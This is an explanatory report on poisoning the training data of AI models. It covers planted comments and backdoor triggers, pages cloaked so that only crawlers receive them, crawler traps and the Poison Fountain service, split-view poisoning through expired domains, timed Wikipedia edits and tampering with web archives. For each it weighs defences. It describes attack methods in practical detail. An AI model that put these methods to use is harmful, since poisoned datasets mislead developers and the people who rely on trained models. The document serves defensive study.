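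The number doesn't carry over to false beliefs either. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the comment experiment trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the 0.001% dose amounted to about 520,000 planted tokens. That is more than was needed to implant the gibberish backdoor in a model ten times larger, but it moved the smaller model's preference by only 11 points before tuning and 2 points after. The likely reason is that the planted comments compete with many ordinary pages about Boeing and Airbus, whereas the trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary training text. Planting a false belief about an obscure brand of pruning saw might be easier than that but harder than implanting the backdoor, because a few hundred planted comments could make up most of the training text about the brand.

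### Pages that only a crawler receives

A visitor to the nursery's page can at least read a planted comment, but a website's owner can use cloaking to plant text that no visitor receives.

*A Whole New World* (2025) explains how a site can tell its visitors apart by details their browsers reveal, such as browser name, fonts, screen resolution and language settings. Many crawlers are easier to recognise because they send their name with each request.

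A site that tries to influence AI training through cloaking sends the crawler an altered page and people the normal one. A suspicious visitor can't find the altered version by looking at the page's source code, because the server never sent it to their computer. Scammers have long used cloaking the other way around, sending a harmless page to security scanners and a fraudulent one to people. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fraudulent sites), 96.5% of which contained some form of cloaking.

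Two kinds of tool use the same idea against AI developers. One is the *crawler trap*, or tarpit, which answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, a well-known trap from January 2025, chooses each word based on which words followed each other in a source text, so its phrases sound plausible but the page as a whole is meaningless. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared another trap, Iocaine, with an ordinary site of similar design. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. In the trap, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when it reached its limit of 1,500 requests.

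A *data-poisoning service* supplies text or program code that looks normal but contains deliberate errors. The best-known one, Poison Fountain, generates new content for every request. Website operators who support the project forward crawlers' requests to it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch in January and quoted its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." He said it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the faulty data.

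Ordinary visitors to a participating site see nothing unusual, because the operator forwards only requests that seem to come from crawlers. Some of the generated pages have public addresses, and anyone who opened a Nepenthes page would soon notice that it was nonsense. Faulty code from Poison Fountain is harder to spot, because the reader has to understand what the program should do.

### How much of this output has reached datasets?

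*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of these tools into Common Crawl. Its researchers collected eight public addresses that Reddit users had reported as running a trap or poisoning service, and downloaded every page Common Crawl had archived from them between January and June 2026. The archive contained generated content from three of the eight.

| Source | Times archived | Distinct documents |
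|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A trap that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The six crawls contain about 2 billion pages each, or about 12 billion in total, so these captures make up roughly one page in 17 million. Hidden instructions to AI systems are far more common, at about one page in 124,000.

The archive holds more trap pages than the 564 documents counted. That count excludes two sites that belong to Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Common Crawl holds another 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites. Traps and services that nobody has announced would also be missing from the count.

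However, all three captured sources belong to the tools' developers. The list included one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Of the other four, one blocked AI crawlers, one needed JavaScript to show its content, one returned only a "too many requests" message, and one contained ordinary blog posts. So there is no confirmed case here of a website that adopted somebody else's tool and got the output into the archive. Adoption may be low, since the developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author in the forum devoted to Poison Fountain.

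A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training dataset, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, which covers crawls up to June 2025. Only Nepenthes was early enough to appear in it. Common Crawl had archived 36 Nepenthes pages across two crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the pages, a garbled passage about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had classed it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

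In the test of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages would be expected to get through, which fits the one page found in the published dataset. But a single page can't confirm the rate, because the same result would be unsurprising if the real rate were 1% or 8%. One meaningless page among hundreds of millions is also very unlikely to affect a model. It matters only because it shows that such a page can reach a published dataset.

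### Why errors don't stop a document

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and ran them through their reproductions of four public pipelines. StarCoder2's pipeline, which selects program code, kept 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work.

Three reviewers checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist or a reversed condition. The share was 65.2% among the documents the pipeline kept, so filtering barely changed it. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so there is no comparable figure for real code, which also has bugs.

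StarCoder2's code comes from public repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the faulty code to GitHub. The study doesn't measure how often that happens, but at least one tool already automates such uploads.

For ordinary text, the results depended heavily on the pipeline.

| Material | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
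| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filters less often than real web pages that passed the language check, and survived C4's about as often. Of those real pages, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better than real pages under both when the comparison includes all the unfiltered pages, but this is misleading because only 28.1% of them were in English.

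FineWeb's filters removed some of the faulty text, but not because of its errors. Most of the faulty text imitates technical documentation, and the filters rejected genuine documentation even more often. Of the 27 reviewer-audited text documents that the filters kept, 23 were defective. Whether text from crawler traps survives also depends largely on its surface format. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's trap, although their text was as meaningless as that of Nepenthes.

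Classifiers trained to recognize good writing have the same weakness. The classifier used to build FineWeb's educational subset gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb documents (1.21 compared with 1.14). DCLM's classifier, tested on its own, scored 42.6% of the faulty text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

The comment experiment, which used a claim about gravity in Australia, supports the same conclusion. Both studies tested filters that measure length, repetition, language and style, none of which shows whether a statement is true or a program works. The filters are working as intended, since developers designed them to remove menus, spam and gibberish. It is unknown whether commercial pipelines do more. Because results for the same text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, no public pipeline is a reliable guide to a private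 one.

### Checking where text comes from, and whether it is right

Since style reveals so little, Graf and colleagues suggest looking at a passage's origin. Text extraction could separate readers' comments from a page's main text, then drop them or filter them more strictly. On the nursery's page, this would remove the stranger's comment and keep the pruning advice. A pipeline could also give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

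Dropping all comments would be the simplest of these measures, and it would bring the 0.13% close to zero wherever the software recognised the comments. Developers would lose some useful discussion along with the spam, and site owners could still plant text in the main page.

Website operators can make it harder to plant text by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, and moderating comments. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comment software, so stricter default settings in WordPress alone would protect a large share of those pages.

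A blocklist of known addresses takes little effort to use against traps and poisoning services. It would have stopped all three sources that reached Common Crawl, because Reddit users had discussed each of them openly. It can't stop a service that nobody has disclosed, or a site that forwards crawlers to such a service under the site's own address. Some services would also be detectable from their responses. Poison Fountain returns generated text for every address, including the one for robots.txt, where a crawler expects a short list of rules.

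Searching for known passages works badly. In 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, each defect that the reviewers confirmed appeared only once. The parts that repeated were genuine material, such as licence notices, which appear all over the web. Removing duplicates cut the blogger's trap from 179 pages to 55, but removed only 16 of the 525 captures from the other two sources.

Checking the content itself is more promising in principle, but results so far are poor. Six language models were given the same instructions as the human reviewers, and their agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Several models flagged about the right number of documents as faulty but picked the wrong ones. The models were best at catching errors that show in a single line, such as a function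 that doesn't exist, and missed more of the errors that require reading the whole document. They were mostly small or older models. The strongest current ones might do better, but would cost much more to run on billions of pages.

Simple automatic tests can make planted code look better than real code. One such test checks whether the other pieces of software that a program imports exist. This check failed for 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code and 10.0% of the real code in The Stack, a widely used collection.

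*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that survived filtering of the training data even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

### Fetching the same page twice

Cloaking requires a different check, because the archived copy doesn't show whether other visitors received something else. A defender can request a page once as a known crawler and once as an ordinary browser from another network, then compare the results. If the crawler's copy of the nursery's page contains three paragraphs praising a pruning saw and the browser's copy doesn't, the difference should be investigated.

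*PhishParrot* uses this approach against fraudulent sites. It visits each site with a browser profile that resembles the site's likely victims, to reveal what the scammers hide from security crawlers. The main weakness, according to the paper, is that sites learn to recognise checks that keep coming from the same or known systems, and send those visitors the harmless page too. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which 23 security crawlers proved vulnerable partly because their browser fingerprints were too similar.

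A mismatch doesn't prove cloaking either. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) notes that automated crawls differ systematically from real people's browsing, and that common automation software changes what websites send. The nursery's page might load its comments only in a full browser, show a different offer each day, or ask visitors from some countries to accept cookies. A useful comparison would ignore such differences and look for changes in the main text. Fetching the page several times under each identity would also show how much it normally varies.

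Cost limits how often anyone can compare different fetches of a page. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026), a study of fake shopping sites, calls full browser rendering expensive and leaves automatic detection of differences between fetches to future work. A developer could instead test one page per host. The August 2026 crawl averaged about 53 pages per host, so this would take about 2% of the work of testing every page. It would catch a server that sends every crawler to a poisoning service, but would probably miss a site that alters a single page.

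### Does rewriting remove planted text?

Rewriting pages with a language model before training could also remove planted text. To test this, Graf and colleagues added four types of attack to pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
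| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is a strong defence against backdoors that need an exact phrase or random characters, including the kind in the 250-document experiment. It is less complete against the third type, where it removed most of the triggers but the harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases.

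Rewriting may do harm when the text contains ordinary false claims. The model is meant to preserve a paragraph's meaning, so it keeps most of the claims and puts them in better English. A clumsy comment about the pruning saw could come out as a neutral, well-written sentence that no longer looks like a comment. A pipeline that uses both methods should separate comments from the main text before it rewrites anything.

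## Can a file change after a dataset's makers have checked it?

Large image datasets usually list only the images' web addresses, so the image at an address may change after the dataset's makers check it and before a developer downloads it. With text from Common Crawl, the developer filters the same archived copy that is later used for training.

### Why do image datasets list addresses instead of including the pictures?

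Size is one reason to publish a dataset as links instead of images. The pictures linked from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image–text pairs, would take up several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are the other reasons, because a list of links doesn't republish anybody's photographs. When the press reported that some of the links led to illegal material, LAION (2023), the nonprofit that made the list, stressed that its datasets contain links and no images.

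Makers of text datasets also sometimes release links instead of documents. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from German academic websites but released only their addresses and descriptions, citing LAION-5B as a precedent. European law is clearer about analysing such a collection than about sharing it.

The published list fixes the address and the caption of each picture, but whoever controls the address still decides what it returns.

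### How does split-view poisoning work?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack that exploits this gap. They call it *split-view poisoning* because the dataset's makers and its later users see different files at the same address. The simplest version relies on domain names, which people rent and lose if they stop paying.

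The plant nursery's photograph of a pruned apple tree could go through these stages:

| Year | Event | What the address returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A dataset's makers download the photograph, check it against its alt text, and list the address and text | The apple tree |
| 2023 | The nursery closes and its domain expires | Nothing |
| 2024 | A stranger registers the domain and puts another picture at the old address | The stranger's picture |
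| 2026 | A developer downloads the dataset | The stranger's picture, which the developer pairs with the nursery's text |

A developer who downloaded the dataset in 2022 would have got the right photograph, but one who tried in 2023 would have got an error. The stranger doesn't need to know when the next download will be, because every download after the purchase returns the new picture. But the stranger can't change the caption or add addresses to the list.

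Someone who inspects the published list won't notice the change, because its entries are the same. Opening the address in a browser may not reveal it either, because a cloaking site could send the replacement only to visitors that give a particular browser name. Carlini and colleagues found that 77% of the requests to domains they had bought gave the same outdated browser name, the default of a popular download program called img2dataset. A developer's own filters receive the new picture, and a low CLIP score might reveal an obvious mismatch with the old caption.

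### How many pictures could somebody have controlled for $60?

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale at the ordinary price. They then ranked the buyable domains by cost per image, using prices from July 2023.

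For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. That is at least 40,800 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M and 74,700 of the 747 million in COYO-700M.

The table shows four of the datasets, with the shares for a $1,000 budget converted into images.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
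|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 190 | at least 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 2,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 204,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 747,000 | at least 5 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of expired domains, but a new dataset isn't safe either. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some of the domains collected earliest had time to expire.

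Carlini and colleagues checked whether anybody still downloaded these lists by buying six expired domains from each dataset and recording the requests those domains received. They returned an error for every image, so they didn't poison anything. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for listed images. For CC3M, 64 of the 2,401 addresses that visited each month met both conditions. Across all the datasets, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned in six months.

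### Would the replacements affect a model?

Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose captions whose pictures were on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of those pictures, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. They tried to make the model assign one particular picture to the wrong category and succeeded in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe and succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

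Those 1,000 pictures were only 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 could have bought far more. But the attacker also needs pictures with suitable captions, which the cheapest domains may not have. The tests measured mistakes on pictures the attacker had chosen in advance, so they don't show that the model became worse in general.

Many developers now replace the original captions with new ones. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, for example, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to caption 19 million pictures from a LAION list. This should weaken the attack, which depends on pairing a picture with the wrong words, because the new caption would describe the replacement picture. It wouldn't help if the picture itself showed something false.

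Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, where a domain reseller returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, they found none, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with at least one changed picture, so they could have missed a small attack.

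Harmless changes make harmful ones hard to find. By April 2022, five months after LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its pictures differed measurably from the originals. The count rose by only 8 million over the next four months. Much of the early difference may therefore come from how the pictures were downloaded and processed rather than from changes on the websites.

### What does a hash check catch, and what does it cost?

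A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file's contents. The dataset's makers can publish the hash of each picture beside its address, and a later user keeps a downloaded file only if

H(x′) = H(x)

where x is the file that the makers checked, x′ is the file that the user received, and H is the hash function, such as SHA-256. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The check therefore catches every replacement made after the makers computed the hash. It can't catch an earlier one, which matters for datasets that took months to build or that added hashes later.

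A hash check also rejects every harmless change. A website may recompress its pictures, crop them or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these gives the file a new hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M pictures from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million |
| Online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |
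| Online with a different hash | 1.8 million |

A strict check would discard 62% of the pictures that were still online and leave a third of the original dataset. A mismatch is also weak evidence of malice. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of CC3M would account for 330 of about 1.8 million mismatches, or one in 5,500.

A *perceptual hash* tolerates small changes to a picture. It reduces the picture to a rough pattern of light and dark areas and encodes the pattern, often in 64 bits. If a website compresses the apple tree picture again, the code stays the same or changes by a few bits, and a user can accept any picture whose code differs by no more than a chosen number of bits. But an attacker can adjust a replacement until its code is close enough to the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful defence. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which still help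 against accidental changes.

Perceptual hashes are particularly weak on documents. Xu and colleagues used them to remove duplicate pictures from the training data for Apertus 1.5, and found that different pages with the same layout could have the same hash. The method was deleting useful examples, so they stopped using it for later document datasets. An integrity check that relies on perceptual hashes could likewise miss changes to the words on a page.

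Hashes also reveal changed files only if the download program checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older datasets of faces, both publish cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could verify them. After they reported the problem, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes of their images. img2dataset also gained an option to verify hashes, but users have to turn it on. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

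For collections without a trusted original, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image–text pair only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many of them. The dataset would also lose anything unique, including the nursery's own photograph.

### How can a deleted Wikipedia edit stay in a dataset?

Developers who want Wikipedia's text normally use its official snapshots, because Wikipedia doesn't allow them to crawl the live site. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the snapshot software copied it. Suppose that at 14:00 somebody adds a false claim to an article about pruning, the software copies the article at 14:20, and a volunteer removes the claim at 14:40. Readers see the correct article again, but the claim remains in the snapshot and in every dataset made from it.

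This is *frontrunning poisoning*, in which someone makes a short-lived change just before a scheduled copy. It depends on knowing roughly when the copy will happen. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, it made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, published the starting time, and copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The pace was also similar each time, so they could estimate

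time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + delay in the previous snapshot

where the delay is how long after the start the software reached that article. Wikipedia doesn't publish the delay, but they reconstructed it from the public record of edits by finding the last edits that a snapshot included and the first that it missed. This reconstruction was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predicting the next snapshot added an error of about half an hour in most cases.

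An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour of the snapshot, and around 32% of the reversions in Carlini and colleagues' data took longer than that. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the snapshot, using cautious assumptions about how many would be made too late and how many volunteers would remove before it was taken.

Timing an edit to a snapshot makes it about nine times more likely to be included. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, and snapshots were about 365 hours apart, so a randomly timed edit would be included in a snapshot in roughly 2.5/365, or 0.7%, of cases.

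Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expect that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from reaching 6.5% of all articles. But someone targeting only one article could try repeatedly and might do better than the estimate.

Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages tested, 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias finish sooner and vary less, so they are easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

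### Do random timing and delays solve it?

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and volunteers needed 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit, the edit would be gone before the copy in about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of cases. This costs almost nothing, but it works less well if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

A more thorough defence would be for Wikipedia to copy the articles, wait a day, and apply any corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that remain by a factor of five. The text would be slightly older, and Wikipedia would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither defence helps with a false claim in an article that nobody checks for weeks.

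Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikimedia adopted either defence. Even without those defences, a developer can use Wikipedia's public edit history to look for text that editors removed soon after a snapshot was taken, and drop it from the snapshot before training.

### Is the problem still current?

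Developers still build datasets from old lists of addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download of DataComp with img2dataset that had processed 371.8 million of 940.9 million addresses by 3 April 2026. *Theia* (2026) required 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, which also consists of links. Many links were dead, and some servers returned error pages disguised as images, so the download program discarded incomplete files and tried another address after each failure. Checks like these find broken files, but a replacement picture that downloads properly would pass.

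There seems to be no recent count of how many listed domains are for sale, but Idahl and colleagues measured how many of their addresses still worked on 3 August 2026. They tried 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs and weighted the results to represent the whole dataset.

| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable, from the February 2013 crawl | 19% | 18% |
| Downloadable, from the June 2025 crawl | 75% | 83% |
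| Downloadable, all crawls | 36% | 40% |
| Extracted text identical to the original | 5% | 8% |

About a quarter of the web pages had become unavailable within 14 months. Some downloads failed because the program obeyed current robots.txt rules, so those pages may still have been online. Universities also rarely give up their domains, so these figures are a poor guide to how many addresses strangers could take over.

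The last row shows that integrity checks can also reject files that haven't changed. Of the PDFs that downloaded, 56% were byte-for-byte identical to the archived file. But only 36% of those identical files gave the same text as before, because the OCR model's output varies between runs. A hash of the extracted text would reject nearly two thirds of the unchanged files, so it is better to hash the PDF itself.

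### What did Re-LAION-5B fix?

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions, one with stricter safety filtering (LAION, 2024). Child protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images and links, which let LAION find matches without opening the images.

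LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford report had identified. Many of these links were probably dead already, according to The Decoder, because child protection organisations also work to get such images taken offline. Old copies of LAION-5B still contain the links, but anyone who has a copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that LAION removed.

Unlike the hashes in an integrity check, these hashes recognise files that experts already know to be harmful, so they can't detect a new picture that somebody puts at an old address. Re-LAION-5B is still a list of about 5.5 billion links, and cleaning it doesn't determine what those links will return next year. Merchant and colleagues used it in 2025, so it remains a working source of training images.

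### What does a pinned revision fix?

A dataset on a site such as Hugging Face can change when its owner corrects or extends it, and the site gives each version its own identifier. The makers of Apertus 1.5 recorded this identifier, called a *pinned revision*, for each of their image and audio sources, which lets others get the same version later. Xu and colleagues publish these records along with the download and processing steps.

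Pinning a dataset to one revision keeps its pictures from changing only if the dataset contains the pictures. If it contains only their addresses, the list stays the same but the files at those addresses can still change, so split-view poisoning remains possible. Apertus 1.5 used both types of source.

Address lists also caused its makers a more immediate problem, because their downloads contacted many domains, including some on security blocklists. Repeated attempts could have led other networks to block the supercomputer they shared with unrelated scientific projects, so they had to send the traffic through a proxy that enforced safety rules. A domain on a blocklist may have changed hands since a dataset's makers visited it, or it may have been unsafe all along.

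The most reliable solution is to distribute the images themselves, as YFCC100M, a collection of photographs and videos, does. But this brings back the problems that led dataset makers to publish lists of links instead. For example, the raw files of MINT-1T, just one of the sources for Apertus, took up about 700 terabytes.

### Can an archived page change too?

Web archives can help recover only some of the original files. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) checked 1,000 addresses from a DataComp collection whose images no longer downloaded, and found records in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for 21.3% of them.

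An archived page can also show something that wasn't there when the archive saved it. Archives that try to preserve a working page store its HTML, pictures and scripts, then rewrite the addresses inside them to point to the stored copies. When somebody opens the page, their browser runs the stored scripts. If the archive failed to rewrite an address, or a script builds one as it runs, the browser may request the content at that address from the live web. Whoever owns the live address then controls part of the archived page, even though the stored HTML hasn't changed.

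In the University of Washington Security Lab's *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner temporarily made a 2011 snapshot of a web page display content from 2017. In some cases, an outsider could do this by buying an expired domain that the archived page still contacted. Split-view poisoning also exploits expired domains.

Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, studied how a website's owner can manipulate archived copies of the site. They built test sites, asked eight archives to save them, and found at least one weakness in every archive. Some attacks use cloaking against the archive's crawler. Others place code in the page that lets the owner alter the snapshot after the archive has saved it. The code can contact the live web or load material that the archive captured later.

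A website can normally restrict where its pages load material from by sending the browser a *content security policy*. Archives tend to remove this policy because it would block their rewritten addresses, and don't always replace it with their own. Kirchner and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this on all eight archives.

Some archives avoid much of the risk by preserving less. Archive.Today removes a page's interactive features and keeps its final appearance. Megalodon, a Japanese archive, has allowed fewer features since a change in January 2025. The other six, including the Wayback Machine, still try to keep pages working, which is valuable to historians but can let old scripts run. The abstract of the Elbsides conference talk *"We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia"* (2026) presents five attacks on archives as a reason to doubt that they preserve pages truthfully, and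 notes that judges and Wikipedia editors rely on archives.

This kind of tampering doesn't affect text that developers extract from Common Crawl's files, because text extraction doesn't run a page's scripts. It can mislead an agent that opens an archived page in a browser, or a person who views the page to check what a dataset's makers saw. A defender can inspect the stored HTML directly, or replay the page without access to the live web and check the capture date of every part that loads.

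## Do image–text filters remove planted images?

A developer who downloads a replaced picture can still filter it out before training. The standard filter for image–text pairs checks whether the picture matches its caption. It will usually reject a photograph of a handbag captioned as an apple tree, but a planted pair can pass if its picture and caption match.

### How does the CLIP score work?

A CLIP-type model has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, which is 512 numbers in one common version. The model learns to make the two lists point in similar directions when the picture and caption belong together. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

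s(i, t) = f(i) · g(t) / (‖f(i)‖ × ‖g(t)‖)

where i is the picture, t is the caption, and f and g are the encoders. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their directions count. The filter keeps the pair if the score reaches a threshold. For LAION-400M the threshold was 0.281, according to Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*.

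Suppose an encoder used only three numbers and turned the plant nursery's photograph into the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The vectors for both captions below also have length 3.

| Caption | Its numbers | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pruned apple tree | (2, −2, 1) | (4 − 2 + 2) / 9 | 0.44 | Kept |
| Cheap flights to Rome | (2, 1, −2) | (4 + 1 − 4) / 9 | 0.11 | Rejected |

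Real scores are much closer together. The average in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, is a little above 0.3, so a small change in the score can decide whether a pair gets in.

### Why do words in a picture raise its score?

CLIP models learn to recognise text in images as well as objects, so a picture that contains its own caption as text can get a high image–text similarity score whatever else it shows.

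In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran OCR on nearly 2 billion pictures from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all the pictures, at least one word of that text also appeared in the caption.

They then painted over the text with the surrounding colours and scored each picture again with its original caption. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text in other pictures.

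| Pictures | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No text | 0.322 |
| Text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Text, with all of it painted over | 0.297 |
| Text, with other areas painted over | 0.326 |

Painting over the text lowered the average score by 0.038, while the control lowered it by only 0.010, so most of the drop came from losing the words. The unaltered pictures averaged just 0.056 above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28, and the words account for about half of that margin (0.028, after subtracting the control).

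The effect may be smaller on unfiltered web pictures. Every picture in the test had passed the filter with its text in place, and some had presumably passed only because of the text.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a picture shows what its caption describes. Checking the best-scoring pairs first wouldn't help a defender much, because Lin and colleagues found that text dominated the top 5%. Even small lettering could dominate a score. But some pictures scored higher after an unrelated watermark or name was removed.

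### Masking the words or mirroring the picture

In 2023, two teams proposed ways to score a picture without its text. Maini and colleagues first sorted 500 pairs from LAION by hand.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| What the picture shows (no text in it) | 46.7% |
| What the picture shows (its text is unrelated) | 9.8% |
| Both what it shows and its text | 19.1% |
| Only its text, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
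| Nothing | 3.7% |

The sample is small, but its total for pictures with text (49.6%) is close to the 54.6% from the much larger OCR count.

T-MARS targets the pairs where only the text in the picture matches the caption. A program finds the areas that contain text, fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and calculates the CLIP score of the masked picture with the original caption. The developer then drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The program only has to locate the text, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to read it.

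In one test, a CLIP-type model trained on 64 million image–text pairs correctly classified 20.4% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Training on only the half with the best ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1% accuracy, and training on the half that T-MARS selected gave 25.8%.

T-MARS masks the text only for scoring, and the model trains on the original pictures. A photograph of an apple tree with an instruction on its label would still match a caption about apple trees, so the pair could pass the filter with the instruction still in the picture.

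*The Devil is in the Details* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method, mirroring each picture before scoring it. Its CLIP models had never trained on mirrored pictures, so they read reversed letters poorly but could still recognize a mirrored apple tree. The method needs no text detector, but it would stop working with a scoring model that had learned to read mirrored text.

Filtering out pictures that contain text can also make models worse at reading. Lin and colleagues trained models on 3 million image–text pairs each. In a test that requires reading, a model trained only on pictures with text answered 19.1% of questions correctly, compared with 13.7% for one trained only on pictures without text. On ordinary questions about pictures, the first model scored 68.9% and the second 71.2%. Yu and colleagues found that their filtered data had too few digits, so they searched for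 pictures containing digits and added 1.6 million. This raised accuracy at recognising digits from 12% to 30%.

Developers of image generators now have another reason not to filter out every picture that contains text, because they want their models to draw legible words. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new open dataset, describes the loss of some charts and quotations to a duplicate filter as a drawback, since such pictures help a model learn to render text. It also cites the training data of Qwen-Image, an image generator, which includes 27.4% design images, compared with 9.3% for design, art and graphics in MONET.

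### What could MONET's filters notice?

MONET is a useful example because Jasper, the company that published it in May 2026, reports how much each step removed. Jasper started with 2.9 billion pairs, mostly from LAION and COYO-700M, and ended with 103.8 million, about 13% of which contain synthetic pictures. The table follows a planted picture through the steps.

| Step | Pairs removed | What it could notice | What it would miss |
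|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size and a score for visual appeal | Nearly 97% of LAION and COYO | A small or crude picture | A large, attractive one |
| Safety filters | 2.5 million | Sexual content, or a link that LAION's safety review had removed | A picture that looks harmless |
| Duplicate removal after the sources were merged | 7.2 million | Many copies of one picture | A picture planted once |
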